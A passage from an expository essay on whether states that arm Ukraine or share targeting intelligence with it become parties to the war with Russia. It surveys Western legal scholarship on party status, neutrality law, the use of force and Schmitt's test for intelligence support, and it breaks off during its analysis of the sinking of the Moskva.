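# Does aiding Ukraine make a state a party to the war? The debate among Western international lawyers

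## What it means in law to be a party to a war

In international law, a party to an armed conflict is a state (or, in some wars, an armed group) that takes part in the conflict itself, so that the laws of war govern its dealings with the enemy. It is usually clear which states are parties, but less so when a state helps one side and keeps its own troops at home. Before December 1941, the United States wanted to give the Allies as much help as the law allowed without joining them. During the Iran–Iraq war, Iran accused Kuwait of having become a party on Iraq's side. In *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne (2024) find the same problem in many, if not all, of the major wars since 1900.

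Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. By 7 March, seventeen NATO members had delivered or approved lethal weapons for Ukraine, according to a list by Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war specialist at the US Military Academy, in the Lieber Institute's *Providing Arms and Materiel to Ukraine* (2022). Their governments had to work out how far they could go in helping Ukraine before they were themselves at war with Russia.

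Western leaders publicly promised not to become parties to the war. *At war?* (Wentker 2023) cites 2022 statements from the White House, the French president, the German chancellor, the Polish and British prime ministers and NATO's secretary general, and notes that several NATO members officially tied their political red lines to the point at which they would become parties. *U.S. and Allied Involvement in the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Konchak 2022) quotes Emmanuel Macron, who called becoming a "co-belligerent" (an older word for a state that is a party on the same side as another) a "red line". He thought that sending tanks or aircraft would "very clearly" cross it. Poland's prime minister would not hand over "offensive weapons" unilaterally, because Poland was not a party to the war. Four days into the invasion, Hungary refused to send any arms.

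NATO and its member states continued to deny being parties to the war after its first months. John Swords, NATO's chief legal adviser, told a conference in Riga that military aid, including weapons, does not make the alliance a party, according to UATV's *Military Aid to Ukraine Does Not Mean NATO Is at War*. A British government lawyer, writing in a personal capacity in EJIL: Talk!'s *Party Status to Armed Conflict*, described NATO states as still clear on this point three years into the war.

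Moscow, meanwhile, tried to widen what counts as joining the war. Vladimir Putin called economic sanctions "akin to an act of war", and the Russian defence ministry warned that a country sheltering Ukrainian warplanes at its bases might count as involved in the conflict. Hathaway and Shapiro (2022), in *Supplying Arms to Ukraine is Not an Act of War*, describe this as a deliberate attempt to blur the line. Even so, it may have helped that both sides were arguing in legal terms. *Moving red lines*, a journal article on the war, argues that legal categories, even when misused, give adversaries a vocabulary for setting limits and renegotiating them. But that works only if both sides can tell where the line is, and the treaties give less guidance on this than one might expect.

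### How an international armed conflict begins

The starting point is Article 2 of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, called Common Article 2 because the same text appears in all four. It applies the Conventions to declared wars and to any other armed conflict between states, even if a government refuses to accept that it is at war. The drafters chose "armed conflict" over "war" because a government that attacks its neighbour can always claim to be carrying out a police action or defending itself, and the broader term makes it harder to avoid the Conventions with such a claim. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a formal role under the Conventions, gave this explanation in 1952 and repeats it in *How is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024).

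The Conventions do not define "armed conflict". Courts and lawyers now use the definition from the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal's 1995 decision in the case of Duško Tadić, which says that an international armed conflict exists when there is a resort to armed force between states. On the ICRC's reading, the threshold is very low. A minor skirmish between two armies can be enough, and so can a one-sided attack that the victim never answers, regardless of casualties or duration. Mistakes do not count, nor do the acts of a soldier who exceeds his authority. The International Law Association disagreed in 2010, and would require organised and intense violence even between sovereign states. The disagreement would matter if a NATO ship and a Russian one exchanged a few shots, but it does not affect whether Russia and Ukraine are at war, because the fighting between them has been heavy enough to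 meet either test.

Whether an armed conflict exists is therefore a question of fact, and a government's description of its own conduct does not settle it. Schmitt argued in "Are We at War?", a May 2022 post in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*, that a state may be a party even if it objects strongly to being called one. So Western denials are good evidence only of how those governments read the law, and Russian accusations don't settle the matter either. Wentker and colleagues add that even a formal Russian declaration of war on a state supporting Ukraine could at most start a separate declared war between Russia and that state. No central authority can rule on these questions, so each state has to classify its own situation.

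The discussion so far concerns how a conflict starts between two states. Some cases of joining an existing conflict are clear. North Korea most likely entered an armed conflict with Ukraine on 23 October 2024, when its troops moved to the front line in large numbers, according to a later post in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium*. The law is less clear about a state that sends rockets or satellite pictures but does not fight. The Geneva Conventions refer constantly to "parties" and plainly assume that several states can be parties on one side, but neither treaty law nor customary law (the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do and accept as binding) explicitly provides a test for when a supporter becomes a party, as Wentker and colleagues acknowledge.

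One response is to apply the ordinary threshold for starting a war to supporting states as well. Hathaway and Shapiro hold that states helping Ukraine become parties if, and only if, they resort to armed force against Russia. Wentker thinks this threshold is too high. Many activities that form part of the fighting in an ongoing war, such as preparing an attack that someone else carries out, would never have started a war by themselves, and Wentker sees no obvious reason to require a state that joins later to do enough to start a new one. On this view, a state could become a party without its own forces using force, a point the British government lawyer called a salutary reminder. It is hard to decide where the lower threshold should be, and the later disputes over targeting intelligence and Wentker's criteria are mostly about that.

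### Three questions that ran together

Some of the early alarm came from confusing separate bodies of law. Officials in Washington reportedly warned that arming Ukraine might make the United States a "co-combatant", which is not a standard legal term. The Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, guessed that the term echoed "co-belligerence" in neutrality law, but said it was hard to be certain.

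Schmitt's March post, the Lieber Institute piece on arms, pulls the strands apart:

- Is the aid a lawful use of force, or a use of force at all? This belongs to *jus ad bellum*, the rules on when a state may use force, chiefly the UN Charter's ban and the right of self-defence.
- Does the aid breach neutrality law? These are the duties of states outside a war, including the traditional duty not to supply arms to either side.
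- Does the aid make the supporter a party? That depends on international humanitarian law, the rules on how states fight and whom they must protect.

Whether a state has breached neutrality law, whether it has become a party to the war and whether it has used force lawfully are separate questions. Neutrality law requires a neutral country to intern soldiers from either side who cross into it to escape the fighting. A country that repeatedly lets them go breaches that law, but it has used no force against anyone and, as Schmitt says, has not become a party. If Western states had agreed to police a no-fly zone at Ukraine's request and had shot down Russian aircraft, they would have become parties as soon as they opened fire. On Schmitt's account, they would also have been acting lawfully, in defence of a state under attack.

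Lawyers disagree about whether sending arms to Ukraine breaches neutrality law, but even a proven breach would not settle whether a state is a party to the war. That depends on what the state actually did. Konchak believes that several NATO states are already parties, a conclusion most of the other writers reject, but accepts that violating neutrality does not by itself end a state's neutral status.

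### What changes when a state becomes a party

Lawyers describe party status as a "choice of law" matter because it determines which rules apply between the supporter and the enemy. The most important of those rules is that an enemy may attack members of a party's armed forces simply because they are members, even when they pose no immediate threat. If the United States became a party to the war in Ukraine, humanitarian law taken alone would let Russian forces target American soldiers and military installations. Any American whom Russia captured would be a protected prisoner of war, and the ICRC would have the right to visit.

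Neutrality law would cease to apply between the new party and Russia, and with it would go the benefits of being neutral, such as the protection of merchant shipping. The new party would also take on duties. It would have to distinguish soldiers from civilians in its own operations and care for the wounded and sick, and Wentker and colleagues argue that it would owe positive duties regarding its partners' conduct too. (The British government lawyer is less sure that being a co-party adds much to the obligations states already have.)

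Party status also matters under the Montreux Convention of 1936, which governs the straits between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Its wartime rules for warships differ depending on whether Turkey is a belligerent. Turkey relied on the convention to restrict warships' access during this war, and it was also on Schmitt's list of states arming Ukraine, so the question of its own status had practical importance.

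Parties to a war traditionally also had rights, including the right to blockade enemy ports and to stop and search merchant ships. Military manuals still include these rights. Wentker doubts that they can permit any force that the UN Charter forbids, though states have never settled how these rights relate to the Charter.

In May 2022 Schmitt thought that, with no American or NATO troops on the ground, the significance of party status was mainly political. That seems right as long as Russian and Western forces are not shooting at each other. If they started, the rules on targeting and prisoners would matter a great deal, but by then nobody would doubt that the Western states were parties.

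### Would Russia gain a right to attack?

Much of the anxiety in Western capitals rested on the belief that becoming a party would entitle Russia to strike back. Wentker cites an example from the German parliament in May 2022 and traces the idea to the law before the UN Charter. Two states that entered a "state of war" could then lawfully "rain death and destruction upon one another", in the words of Stephen Neff, a historian of the law of war.

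Most writers in this debate say that the UN Charter's ban on force between states still applies after fighting begins. The Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and each use of force must comply with both the Charter and humanitarian law. As the victim of an armed attack, Ukraine may ask other states for help, including armed help, under the right of collective self-defence. A state whose help is necessary and proportionate acts lawfully, whether or not it becomes a party to the war. Russia could not plead self-defence against that state, because "there is no right of self-defence against a lawful act of self-defence", as Wentker and colleagues put it. A Russian strike on it would be another breach of the Charter.

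If a Russian missile crew shoots down a Western plane enforcing that no-fly zone, the crew has not broken humanitarian law, because the pilot is a combatant. Russia has still broken the Charter, because the Charter's ban on force applies between states. The crew is responsible only for how it fights.

The argument depends on Russia being the aggressor. These writers treat that as beyond serious dispute, but the Russian government claims to be acting in self-defence. Wentker and colleagues point out that in most wars both sides believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are acting lawfully under the UN Charter, and that humanitarian law then provides more specific guidance on the battlefield. A Russian commander who accepts his government's case and thinks that Poland has become a party will find no rule of humanitarian law that forbids attacking Polish bases. States can also retaliate without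 a good legal argument. Konchak recalls that the Soviet Union covertly attacked Pakistan during the Afghan war of the 1980s because Pakistan was supplying the mujahideen.

On a minority view, the Western fear would be legally sound, because a state that became a party to the war would lose the UN Charter's protection against Russia. This view holds that once two states are parties to the same international armed conflict, humanitarian law alone determines whether force between them is lawful. Wentker attributes it to Heiskanen and Leroux, in a 2015 book on war reparations, and to Konchak.

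Konchak's article only partly supports this view. It does state that parties have "expansive authorities" to use force against each other's armed forces and infrastructure, but also that a Russian attack on a NATO member would be unlawful because it would escalate an illegal war. Konchak thinks Russia's "other peacetime obligations" towards that state might lapse, but does not specify them. The article's larger argument is that NATO states should admit to being parties, because this would strengthen the case for using force against great powers that finance aggression by others.

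Wentker rejects the minority view, arguing that the Charter's ban applies to individual acts of force and does not distinguish between states at peace and states already at war. The preamble to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions supports this reading, stating that nothing in the protocol or the Conventions legitimises aggression or any other force contrary to the Charter. Wentker also cites the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, which in 2009 awarded compensation for wartime acts that violated *jus ad bellum* but not humanitarian law. A defender of the minority view could perhaps answer that such damage flowed from the decision to start the war, so the award does not prove that every later strike needs its own justification under the Charter. The wording of the ban is harder to answer, because it contains no exception for states already fighting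 each other.

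## Why sending weapons was not thought enough

Four days after the invasion, the European Union set aside €450 million for military equipment for Ukraine, and by February 2023 it had raised the sum to €3.12 billion. Van Steenberghe notes in *Military Assistance to Ukraine* (2023) that the money came from a fund the EU had never before used for lethal aid. Germany gave up a long-standing policy against sending lethal weapons into conflict zones. Most lawyers who wrote about these deliveries concluded that they did not make the suppliers parties to the war.

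Schmitt gave an early version of the argument in his Lieber Institute post of 7 March 2022. Lawyers had mostly studied how much support makes a foreign backer a party to a civil war. For a war between states, he applied the test for whether one has begun, which requires at least some hostilities between the two states. Under that test, a government that ships missiles to Kyiv has not fought Russia, so no armed conflict exists between them, however much damage Ukraine does with the missiles.

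Schmitt also drew an analogy with the Tadić case, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that a foreign state does not turn a civil war into a war between states just by "equipping and financing" an armed group. If arming rebels does not put the supplier at war with the government they are fighting, he saw no reason why arming a government should put the supplier at war with that government's enemy.

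The analogy is weaker than the point about hostilities. The tribunal was deciding how closely a state must control an armed group before the group's fighting counts as the state's own. Nobody seriously thinks that the United States or Germany controls the Ukrainian army, but a state can join a war without controlling its partner.

Schmitt did think that some support could make a state a party. His clearest example was a state that helps plan a combat operation and gives it essential help, where the operation would have started an armed conflict if that state had carried it out alone. If American officers helped plan a raid on a Russian airfield that Ukraine could not have mounted without them, the United States would be a party on Schmitt's view, even if only Ukrainians flew the planes. This is a little hard to reconcile with the main argument, because the Americans in the example would not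 have fired at anyone either. Schmitt left the harder cases aside in March and offered a fuller test in a Lieber Institute post in May, after reports about shared intelligence.

This reasoning does not depend on the kind of weapon. Wentker, who reaches the same result on arms through separate criteria, says explicitly that neither the type of equipment nor training Ukrainian soldiers to use it makes a difference. Macron's idea that sending tanks or aircraft would make the supplier a party to the war therefore has little support in the legal writing. *Co-belligerency or When Does a State Become a Party* (2022), published by IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute, also concludes that arms transfers to Kyiv do not make the suppliers co-belligerents.

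Konchak set a lower threshold of "significant operational, logistical, or intelligence support" to a state already fighting. Because this test counts logistics, it could cover much ordinary military aid, and it would be hard to say when that aid became significant.

### What the old law demanded of neutrals

Five days after Schmitt's post, Hathaway and Shapiro approached the question through its history. They thought Russia's complaint would once have been valid.

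From the seventeenth century, European states developed rules for countries that wanted to stay out of a war. A belligerent could not send troops into a neutral state's territory or, unless the two already had an alliance, force it to fight. The neutral state could also keep trading with both sides. During the wars of the French Revolution, Americans sold France food it would have starved without, and Britain did not complain that they were supplying its enemy. In return, the neutral state had to be strictly impartial. The eighteenth-century jurist Vattel wrote that if it favoured one side, it could not complain when the other treated it as "an adherent and confederate of his enemy". Thomas Jefferson quoted the passage to the French ambassador in 1793, when France was seeking American favours against Britain.

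The duty of impartiality followed from the right to wage war. At that time, states could lawfully go to war to repair wrongs done to them, and an outside state that traded with only one side interfered with the other side's right to do so. According to Hathaway and Shapiro, this made the outside state an ally of its trading partner, and the other side could attack it even though it had not fought.

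The Kellogg–Briand Pact outlawed war in 1928. In 1941 Robert Jackson, then US Attorney General, used the pact to defend Lend-Lease, the programme under which the United States armed Germany's enemies before entering the war itself. He argued that an aggressor no longer had a right to wage war, so other states no longer had the same reason to treat it impartially. He claimed only that the pact gave them a right to discriminate against the aggressor, not a duty.

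He had consulted Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer, who had already noted the change in 1935 when revising the standard treatise of the day. Tang (2026) quotes the treatise's 1952 edition, in which neutral states may still decide for themselves whether to use their legal right to act on their "moral obligation to discriminate against the aggressor".

Hathaway and Shapiro argue that the UN Charter confirmed this change in 1945 and that later practice reflects it. States now impose economic sanctions in response to illegal wars so routinely that legal challenges to sanctions are unusual. If the war had broken out "in 1922 rather than 2022", they write, Putin would have had a good legal argument that supplying arms could make a state a party, but states have since abolished the right on which that argument relies.

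Neutral governments once had to treat both sides alike in matters such as trade, but a stricter rule barred them from arming either side. Sanctions are evidence that impartiality in trade has declined, but that decline does not by itself show that governments may now send weapons.

### Did the suppliers breach neutrality law?

The rule on arms is clearest in the 1907 Hague convention on naval war, which forbids neutral governments from supplying a belligerent with warships, ammunition or war material of any kind. The companion convention on land war mentions only private exports, which a neutral state need not prevent. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor of public law, argued in *Neutrality in the War against Ukraine* (Articles of War, 2022) that the land convention implicitly contains the same ban.

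Heintschel von Heinegg had long opposed "qualified neutrality", the view that a state outside a war may favour the victim of aggression without breaching neutrality law. In most wars both sides claim to be defending themselves, and he thought that if every neutral government could decide for itself who the aggressor was, neutrality law could no longer stop wars from escalating. He had accepted an exception only where the UN Security Council had identified the aggressor.

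On 1 March 2022 he changed his position for Ukraine, which he called a "game changer". Russia had blocked the Security Council with its veto, Putin's justification for the invasion had no basis in fact or law, and an overwhelming number of states had condemned it. He concluded that those states could arm Ukraine with offensive as well as defensive weapons.

Schmitt found this convincing. He thought that if the 1907 rules had survived unchanged, every state that helped a victim in collective self-defence would breach them. But he did not want to discard neutrality law altogether, because it still protects outside states from a war when the Security Council fails to act.

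Heintschel von Heinegg's old objection may still apply to his own exception, since each government still has to judge for itself that Russia's case is baseless. Condemnation by other states partly fills the role he had wanted the Security Council to play. More than 140 states recognised in the UN General Assembly that Russia had attacked Ukraine, and few future wars are likely to produce that much agreement. He accepted that the case might be exceptional.

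Van Steenberghe disagrees with the common argument that, because a state may lawfully fight for Ukraine in collective self-defence, it may also take the lesser step of sending weapons. In this view, neutrality law stops applying to a state that fights because it has chosen to become a belligerent. A state that only sends weapons is trying to stay out of the war, so it must still follow neutrality law.

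Van Steenberghe still thinks that qualified neutrality may be turning into customary law. Many different states had armed Ukraine, and only Switzerland had said that doing so breached the duty of impartiality. Even Russia had not. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the suppliers had offered no clear legal argument of their own and mostly repeated that they were helping Ukraine defend itself.

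Critics of the doctrine also have a more principled objection. Humanitarian law binds the aggressor and the victim equally, and they argue that neutrality law should likewise apply regardless of who started the war. Van Steenberghe answers that this principle of equality does not extend to neutrality law, which is a separate body of law. Parish (2025), in *The Principle of Separation and the Law of Neutrality*, also thinks the objection has limited force, but describes the recent rise of qualified neutrality as "highly controversial". Evelyne Schmid's article *Optional but Not Qualified* (2025) links the dispute to a deeper disagreement over how international law should achieve peace.

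Heller and Trabucco (2022), in *The Legality of Weapons Transfers to Ukraine Under International Law*, conclude that the transfers probably violate neutrality law. Russia would then be entitled to take countermeasures, otherwise unlawful steps a state may take in response to another state's breach. It might, for instance, suspend a treaty obligation it owes Poland. Heller and Trabucco also hold that Russia may attack the transferred weapons under humanitarian law, and that suppliers could bear responsibility if evidence emerges that Ukraine's military used Western weapons to commit war crimes.

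The old law let a belligerent answer a breach of neutrality with forcible reprisals, but the UN Charter now prohibits these, so countermeasures against a state that supplies weapons cannot include bombing it. Van Steenberghe also does not think that arms deliveries could ever amount to an armed attack that would justify self-defence.

Heller and Trabucco disagree with other writers about neutrality but agree with them about party status. They state expressly that providing weapons does not make the suppliers co-belligerents in Russia's war with Ukraine.

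### Why a breach does not make a state a party

That combination would be harder to defend if the American law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith were right. In a 2005 *Harvard Law Review* article, they proposed that a state can become a co-belligerent through "systematic or significant violations" of its duties as a neutral. Western governments have openly sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons for years, so if those deliveries breach neutrality law at all, the breach is surely systematic.

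Rebecca Ingber, another American law professor, replied that the proposal rested on "flawed doctrinal grounds". She argued, in a criticism Schmitt quotes with approval, that Bradley and Goldsmith had taken largely obsolete rules made for states and applied them to a conflict with a terrorist group. That criticism does not apply to Ukraine, where the war is between states. She also argued that they had overstated the consequences of breaching neutrality even under the old law, and this criticism does apply to Ukraine. If Ingber is right, Putin's argument might have been weaker, even in 1922, than Hathaway and Shapiro allow.

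Schmitt himself replies with his example of the country that repeatedly lets foreign soldiers go instead of interning them. That country's breaches of neutrality are systematic too, yet it has not joined the war. The Congressional Research Service (2022) likewise advised the US Congress that violating neutrality would not by itself make the United States a co-belligerent.

Wentker gives further reasons for separating the two questions. Only a neutral state can breach the duties of neutrality, so it is odd to say that a breach ends the neutrality on which those duties depend. The old law also gave belligerents particular measures for enforcing those duties against neutral states, which they would have had little need for if every serious offender had become an enemy.

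His most important argument is that a test based on breaches of neutrality could treat a state that arms the aggressor differently from one that arms the victim, even when both do the same thing. If one state sent rockets to Russia and another sent the same rockets in the same numbers to Ukraine, only Russia's supplier would breach neutrality, assuming qualified neutrality is good law. The test could therefore make Russia's supplier a party to the war but not Ukraine's. The same would be true if both suppliers went much further and helped to direct the fighting. Whether humanitarian law applied to a state would then depend on whether it backed the right side, but humanitarian law is meant to regulate wars regardless of which side is right.

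This argument seems decisive against Bradley and Goldsmith's proposal as a general test. It also means that Western governments cannot prove they are not parties to the war merely by showing that their aid to Ukraine is lawful.

### Is arming a state a use of force?

Whether the suppliers are themselves using force against Russia is a separate question under *jus ad bellum*. It is close to the question of party status because, under Hathaway and Shapiro's test, a state joins the war if it resorts to armed force against Russia. If sending rockets counted as armed force, their test would make the suppliers parties.

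The main authority is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The judges held that this "can certainly be said to involve the threat or use of force", though merely funding the rebels did not. They also held that such help falls short of an armed attack, so it would not have allowed Nicaragua to respond with force in self-defence.

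In March 2022 Schmitt suggested that the same logic arguably covers arms for a state, since a state's army can do much more harm than a rebel group. He and Casey Biggerstaff, a US Army lawyer, later developed this into a theory of "indirect force". In *Can Aid or Assistance Be a Use of Force?*, Biggerstaff writes that the relevant factors include the supplier's intent, how directly the aid contributes to the fighting and how much difference it makes. He considers the threshold quite high but thinks some suppliers have probably crossed it because of the quantity and quality of their aid. He has no doubt that they are acting lawfully, in collective self-defence of Ukraine.

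Orakhelashvili, in *Of apples, oranges and analogies*, rejects the theory. He argues that a state uses force by fighting an enemy itself, whereas a state that sends arms only enables someone else to fight, or to fight better. He also thinks the contras are a poor comparison, because using rebels to intrude into another country is very different from helping a country defend itself. He warns that the theory could make the United States and its allies parties to a war with Russia, as if their own armies had been fighting it.

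That last point explains why governments would dislike the theory, but does not make it wrong. Their own statements are better evidence against it. In May 2022 the German government told parliament that its arms deliveries supported Ukraine's individual right of self-defence and did not amount to collective self-defence. The Charter requires states acting in self-defence to report to the Security Council, and the suppliers have not reported their aid. Green, in *The provision of weapons and logistical support to Ukraine*, a 2023 journal editorial, takes this as a sign that they do not believe they are using force, but recognises that they also have political reasons not to say so. He doubts the Nicaragua ruling, because he sees little difference between giving a group weapons and giving it the money to buy them.

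Green adds that even if arming Ukraine were a use of force, this would not make the suppliers parties, though Russia would have a better basis for saying that it did. Van Steenberghe links the two questions more closely. He distinguishes the Nicaragua case because the judges there linked force to interference in a country's internal affairs, and Western aid to Ukraine involves no such interference inside Russia. He then borrows a test from the debate over party status, which is whether the support contributes directly to a specific military action. Weapons that Ukraine can use as it chooses do not meet this test, but intelligence supplied so that Ukraine can destroy a particular Russian target arguably does.

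## Intelligence that helped Ukraine strike particular targets

In the first weeks of the war, members of Congress worried that the United States was withholding intelligence that would help Ukraine strike particular targets. Reports said that Ukraine was not getting "real-time targeting data" on Russian positions. According to *The United States and Allies Provide Military and Intelligence Support to Ukraine* (Eichensehr 2022), the White House then reportedly changed its guidance to the Pentagon and the spy agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles. By mid-April, the United States was reportedly supplying targeting data that would help Ukraine attack Russian forces in Donbas and Crimea, where it had previously shared only information about Russian capabilities. On 3 May, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told Congress that the United States had "opened the pipes".

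By then journalists were reporting how Ukraine used the intelligence. In late April NBC quoted a former senior intelligence official who said that Ukraine had moved air defences and aircraft before Russian attacks, so that Russia was "cratering empty fields". On 4 May the New York Times reported that American intelligence had helped Ukraine kill Russian generals. The United States had concentrated on locating the Russian army's mobile headquarters. Ukraine combined those locations with its own intelligence, including intercepted messages that showed that senior officers were there, then fired on the headquarters. Ukrainian officials claimed to have killed about twelve generals, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2022). On 5 May NBC reported that American intelligence had also helped Ukraine sink the *Moskva*, the cruiser that led Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

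The officials behind these stories were anonymous, but Schmitt found the reports broadly credible. A European official quoted in Axios' *EU official warns against "inappropriate communication" on intel-sharing with Ukraine* (2022) feared that such talk could "trigger an unexpected reaction" from Russia. Nobody now seriously disputes that the sharing took place. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, states as fact that the United States gave Ukraine "highly sensitive intelligence". The dispute is about how precise the intelligence was and what the Americans meant Ukraine to do with it.

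### The denials, the limits and Russia's accusation

"We did not provide Ukraine with specific targeting information for the Moskva," said John Kirby, the Pentagon's spokesman, in a statement carried by Just Security. He added that the Americans took no part in the decision to strike the ship and did not know that Ukraine intended to do so. He also said that the United States did not provide the locations of senior military leaders or take part in Ukraine's targeting decisions. The Washington Examiner's *Actionable US intelligence proving to be the 'difference maker'* called this "a non-denial denial of sorts". The New York Times had written about the locations of headquarters, which Kirby did not deny sharing. Fortune (2022) reported that Adrienne Watson, a spokeswoman for the National Security Council, said the United States did not share intelligence with the intention of killing generals.

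A week later the Washington Post described the US government's own limits on sharing intelligence with Ukraine. According to The Moscow Times' summary of the report, *U.S. Curbs Intelligence Sharing With Ukraine* (2022), American agencies could not share information that would help Ukraine hit targets outside its borders or kill the most senior Russian officers, including Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov. Scott Anderson, a former State Department official, told the Post that if the United States supplied "targeting information", Ukraine's forces would be acting as an American proxy, and that this might come close to attacking Russia.

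The limit on targets inside Russia did not last. According to the Ukrainian site dev.ua, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the United States would soon provide intelligence for strikes on energy infrastructure deep in Russia and was asking NATO allies to do the same. Washington had briefly suspended intelligence sharing earlier that year. By 2026, according to a Politico report cited in Euromaidan Press' *US rebuilt full intelligence sharing with Ukraine*, it had restored sharing to its previous peak and was helping Ukraine with long-range strikes inside Russia.

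On 7 May 2022, Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament, said that the United States was directly participating in hostilities against Russia because it "essentially coordinates and develops military operations", as translated in The Hill's *Russian official claims US participating in direct hostilities with his country*. He stressed that he was not talking only about arms. TASS reported that Volodin treated President Biden's complaint about the leaks as a confession. The White House said Biden had complained because the leaks exaggerated the American role.

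Moscow did not hold this position consistently. Van Steenberghe cites a Russian statement to the UN Security Council in September 2022 that treated some supporting states as already parties, and another from November that described them as only close to becoming parties. Both referred to direct participation in the fighting. Russia and the United States therefore seemed to disagree mainly about the facts. Washington denied giving the most specific kind of help but did not argue that such help would be legally irrelevant.

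### Greenwood and the Red Cross committee

Before 2022, the best-known statement on the question came from Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer who later sat on the International Court of Justice. In a 2008 handbook, he wrote that a state that supports another's acts of war generally commits an act of war itself if its support is "closely related in space and time" to measures that harm the enemy. In his view, cooperation in producing arms would not be enough, nor would financial, political or intelligence support.

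Greenwood's exclusion of intelligence is hard to reconcile with his own test. If an American officer sends the coordinates of a headquarters and a Ukrainian battery fires on it ten minutes later, the help comes almost immediately before the harm. Intelligence sharing may have been slower when he wrote. Coventry (2024), in *Neutrality and Inter-State Intelligence Sharing During International Armed Conflict*, points out that a state far from the fighting can now find a mobile air-defence system and send its position to an ally before the system moves. He cites media reports of a portal through which Ukraine could receive details of Russian positions within 30 minutes to an hour of the Americans obtaining them.

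Schmitt agreed with Greenwood that the support must be directly connected to harm, but not that intelligence could never qualify. In his May 2022 post for the Lieber Institute, he looked for a better test in the ICRC's support-based approach. The ICRC had published it in 2015 for foreign forces that help a government fight an armed group. Under this approach, a foreign state becomes a party if:

- an armed conflict with the group already exists;
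- the state's actions relate to the conduct of hostilities, meaning the actual fighting;
- those actions support one of the parties;
- the state has officially decided to give that support.

The state's actions need not be enough on their own to start a conflict, but they must directly affect the enemy's ability to carry out military operations. Help that only lets the government build up its forces does not count, so arms deliveries would normally be excluded.

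Tristan Ferraro, a legal adviser at the ICRC, wrote in two articles that a foreign state becomes a party to a conflict if, for example, it transports a government's troops to the front line, refuels that government's fighter jets during air operations, or helps to plan and coordinate its attacks. Providing intelligence "used immediately in the conduct of hostilities" also makes the state a party. Even if the foreign state never fires a shot, its help in each case is an integral part of a specific operation that harms the enemy.

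The ICRC designed this approach for wars against armed groups, and Wentker notes that Ferraro explicitly confined it to such wars in his 2015 article. Two years later, Cordula Droege and David Tuck suggested in a post that similar reasoning could apply to wars between states. Schmitt thought this made sense, because he could not see why the same act should make a state a party to one kind of war and not the other.

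One possible reason is that fighting with an armed group must be protracted before it counts as an armed conflict, so a foreign state that joined in only occasionally might never reach that threshold by itself. The support-based approach prevents such a state from escaping humanitarian law. Between states, a single deliberate attack is usually enough to start an armed conflict, so a state that fights is covered without a special rule. Extending the approach to wars between states therefore mainly affects supporters that do no fighting, and Hathaway and Shapiro would leave those states out. Schmitt's argument for consistency is still attractive, but someone who shares their view has no particular reason to accept it.

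### Schmitt's four factors

Schmitt, who had already concluded that sending arms was not enough, proposed four factors for judging intelligence and other support:

- **Intent.** Did the supporting state mean to contribute to specific combat operations by its partner, or to frustrate specific operations by the enemy?
- **Benefit.** How much did the support help those operations or hinder the enemy's?
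- **Integration.** How integral was the support to the operation, or to the defence against one?
- **Immediacy.** How soon after receiving the intelligence did the partner use it?

Schmitt does not say how to weigh these factors against each other. Benefit, integration and immediacy are matters of degree, so strong evidence on one could perhaps make up for weaker evidence on another. But in his examples, a state that lacks intent is not a party, however useful its intelligence turns out to be.

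For intelligence, the factors roughly follow the levels at which armies plan. Strategic intelligence, such as an assessment of what Russia wants from the war, is too general to make a state a party. So is broad operational intelligence, which concerns a whole campaign: the main directions of attack in eastern Ukraine, the units Russia has there, how it supplies them and how good their morale is. Neither is specific enough to aim a missile. Tactical intelligence can be precise and timely enough to use in a particular attack. If the United States gives Ukrainian forces the exact location of a Russian target so that they can strike it, it becomes a party on Schmitt's test.

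When two states share equally precise intelligence, the timing can affect how much each contributes to a strike. Wentker cites a September 2022 report in the German newspaper *Die Zeit* that Germany's foreign intelligence service had given Ukraine targeting intelligence, though not in real time. A week's delay wouldn't make the position of a bridge less useful, but it could make the position of a mobile headquarters worthless, and Germany's contribution to any later strike would then be weaker.

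Schmitt's test also covers warnings. If American intelligence lets a Ukrainian air-defence crew move its launcher before a Russian missile arrives, the United States has helped defeat a specific Russian operation. That fits the ICRC's idea of a collective conduct of hostilities, which includes hampering the enemy's operations as well as attacking its forces. The warning also leaves the crew able to keep shooting at Russian aircraft.

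Many people would still find this result odd, because the Americans have only helped Ukrainian soldiers get out of the way. It also departs from Greenwood, who asked whether the support was close to measures that harm the enemy. Russia loses a missile when it hits an empty field, but it is a stretch to call moving the Ukrainian launcher a harmful measure. Schmitt would presumably answer that defence is part of fighting. If so, the NBC report about air defences is as much of a problem for Washington as the reports about generals, even though it caused less alarm.

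The limits reported in May 2022 would not have solved that problem. They protected the most senior officers and targets outside Ukraine, but under Schmitt's test a target's rank and location make no difference. Precise coordinates for an ordinary artillery battery in Donbas would count as much as Gerasimov's. The limits make more sense as an attempt to avoid provoking Russia. Early in the war, an anonymous American official quoted by Eichensehr warned that Putin did not share the American legal definition of entering the war.

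### The sinking of the *Moskva*

According to NBC's sources, Ukraine asked the United States to identify a ship. The Americans replied that it was the *Moskva* and confirmed its location. They did not know that Ukraine was going to attack it and had no part in the decision. They said they shared maritime intelligence to help Ukraine defend itself against attacks by the Russian navy.

If this account is accurate and Ukraine relied on the reply when it fired, the intelligence clearly benefited a specific operation. It was probably also immediate, since a ship's position soon goes out of date. It is harder to tell whether it was integral. Ukraine had evidently found a ship already, and might have attacked without knowing which one it was, or might have held back its missiles until it was sure.

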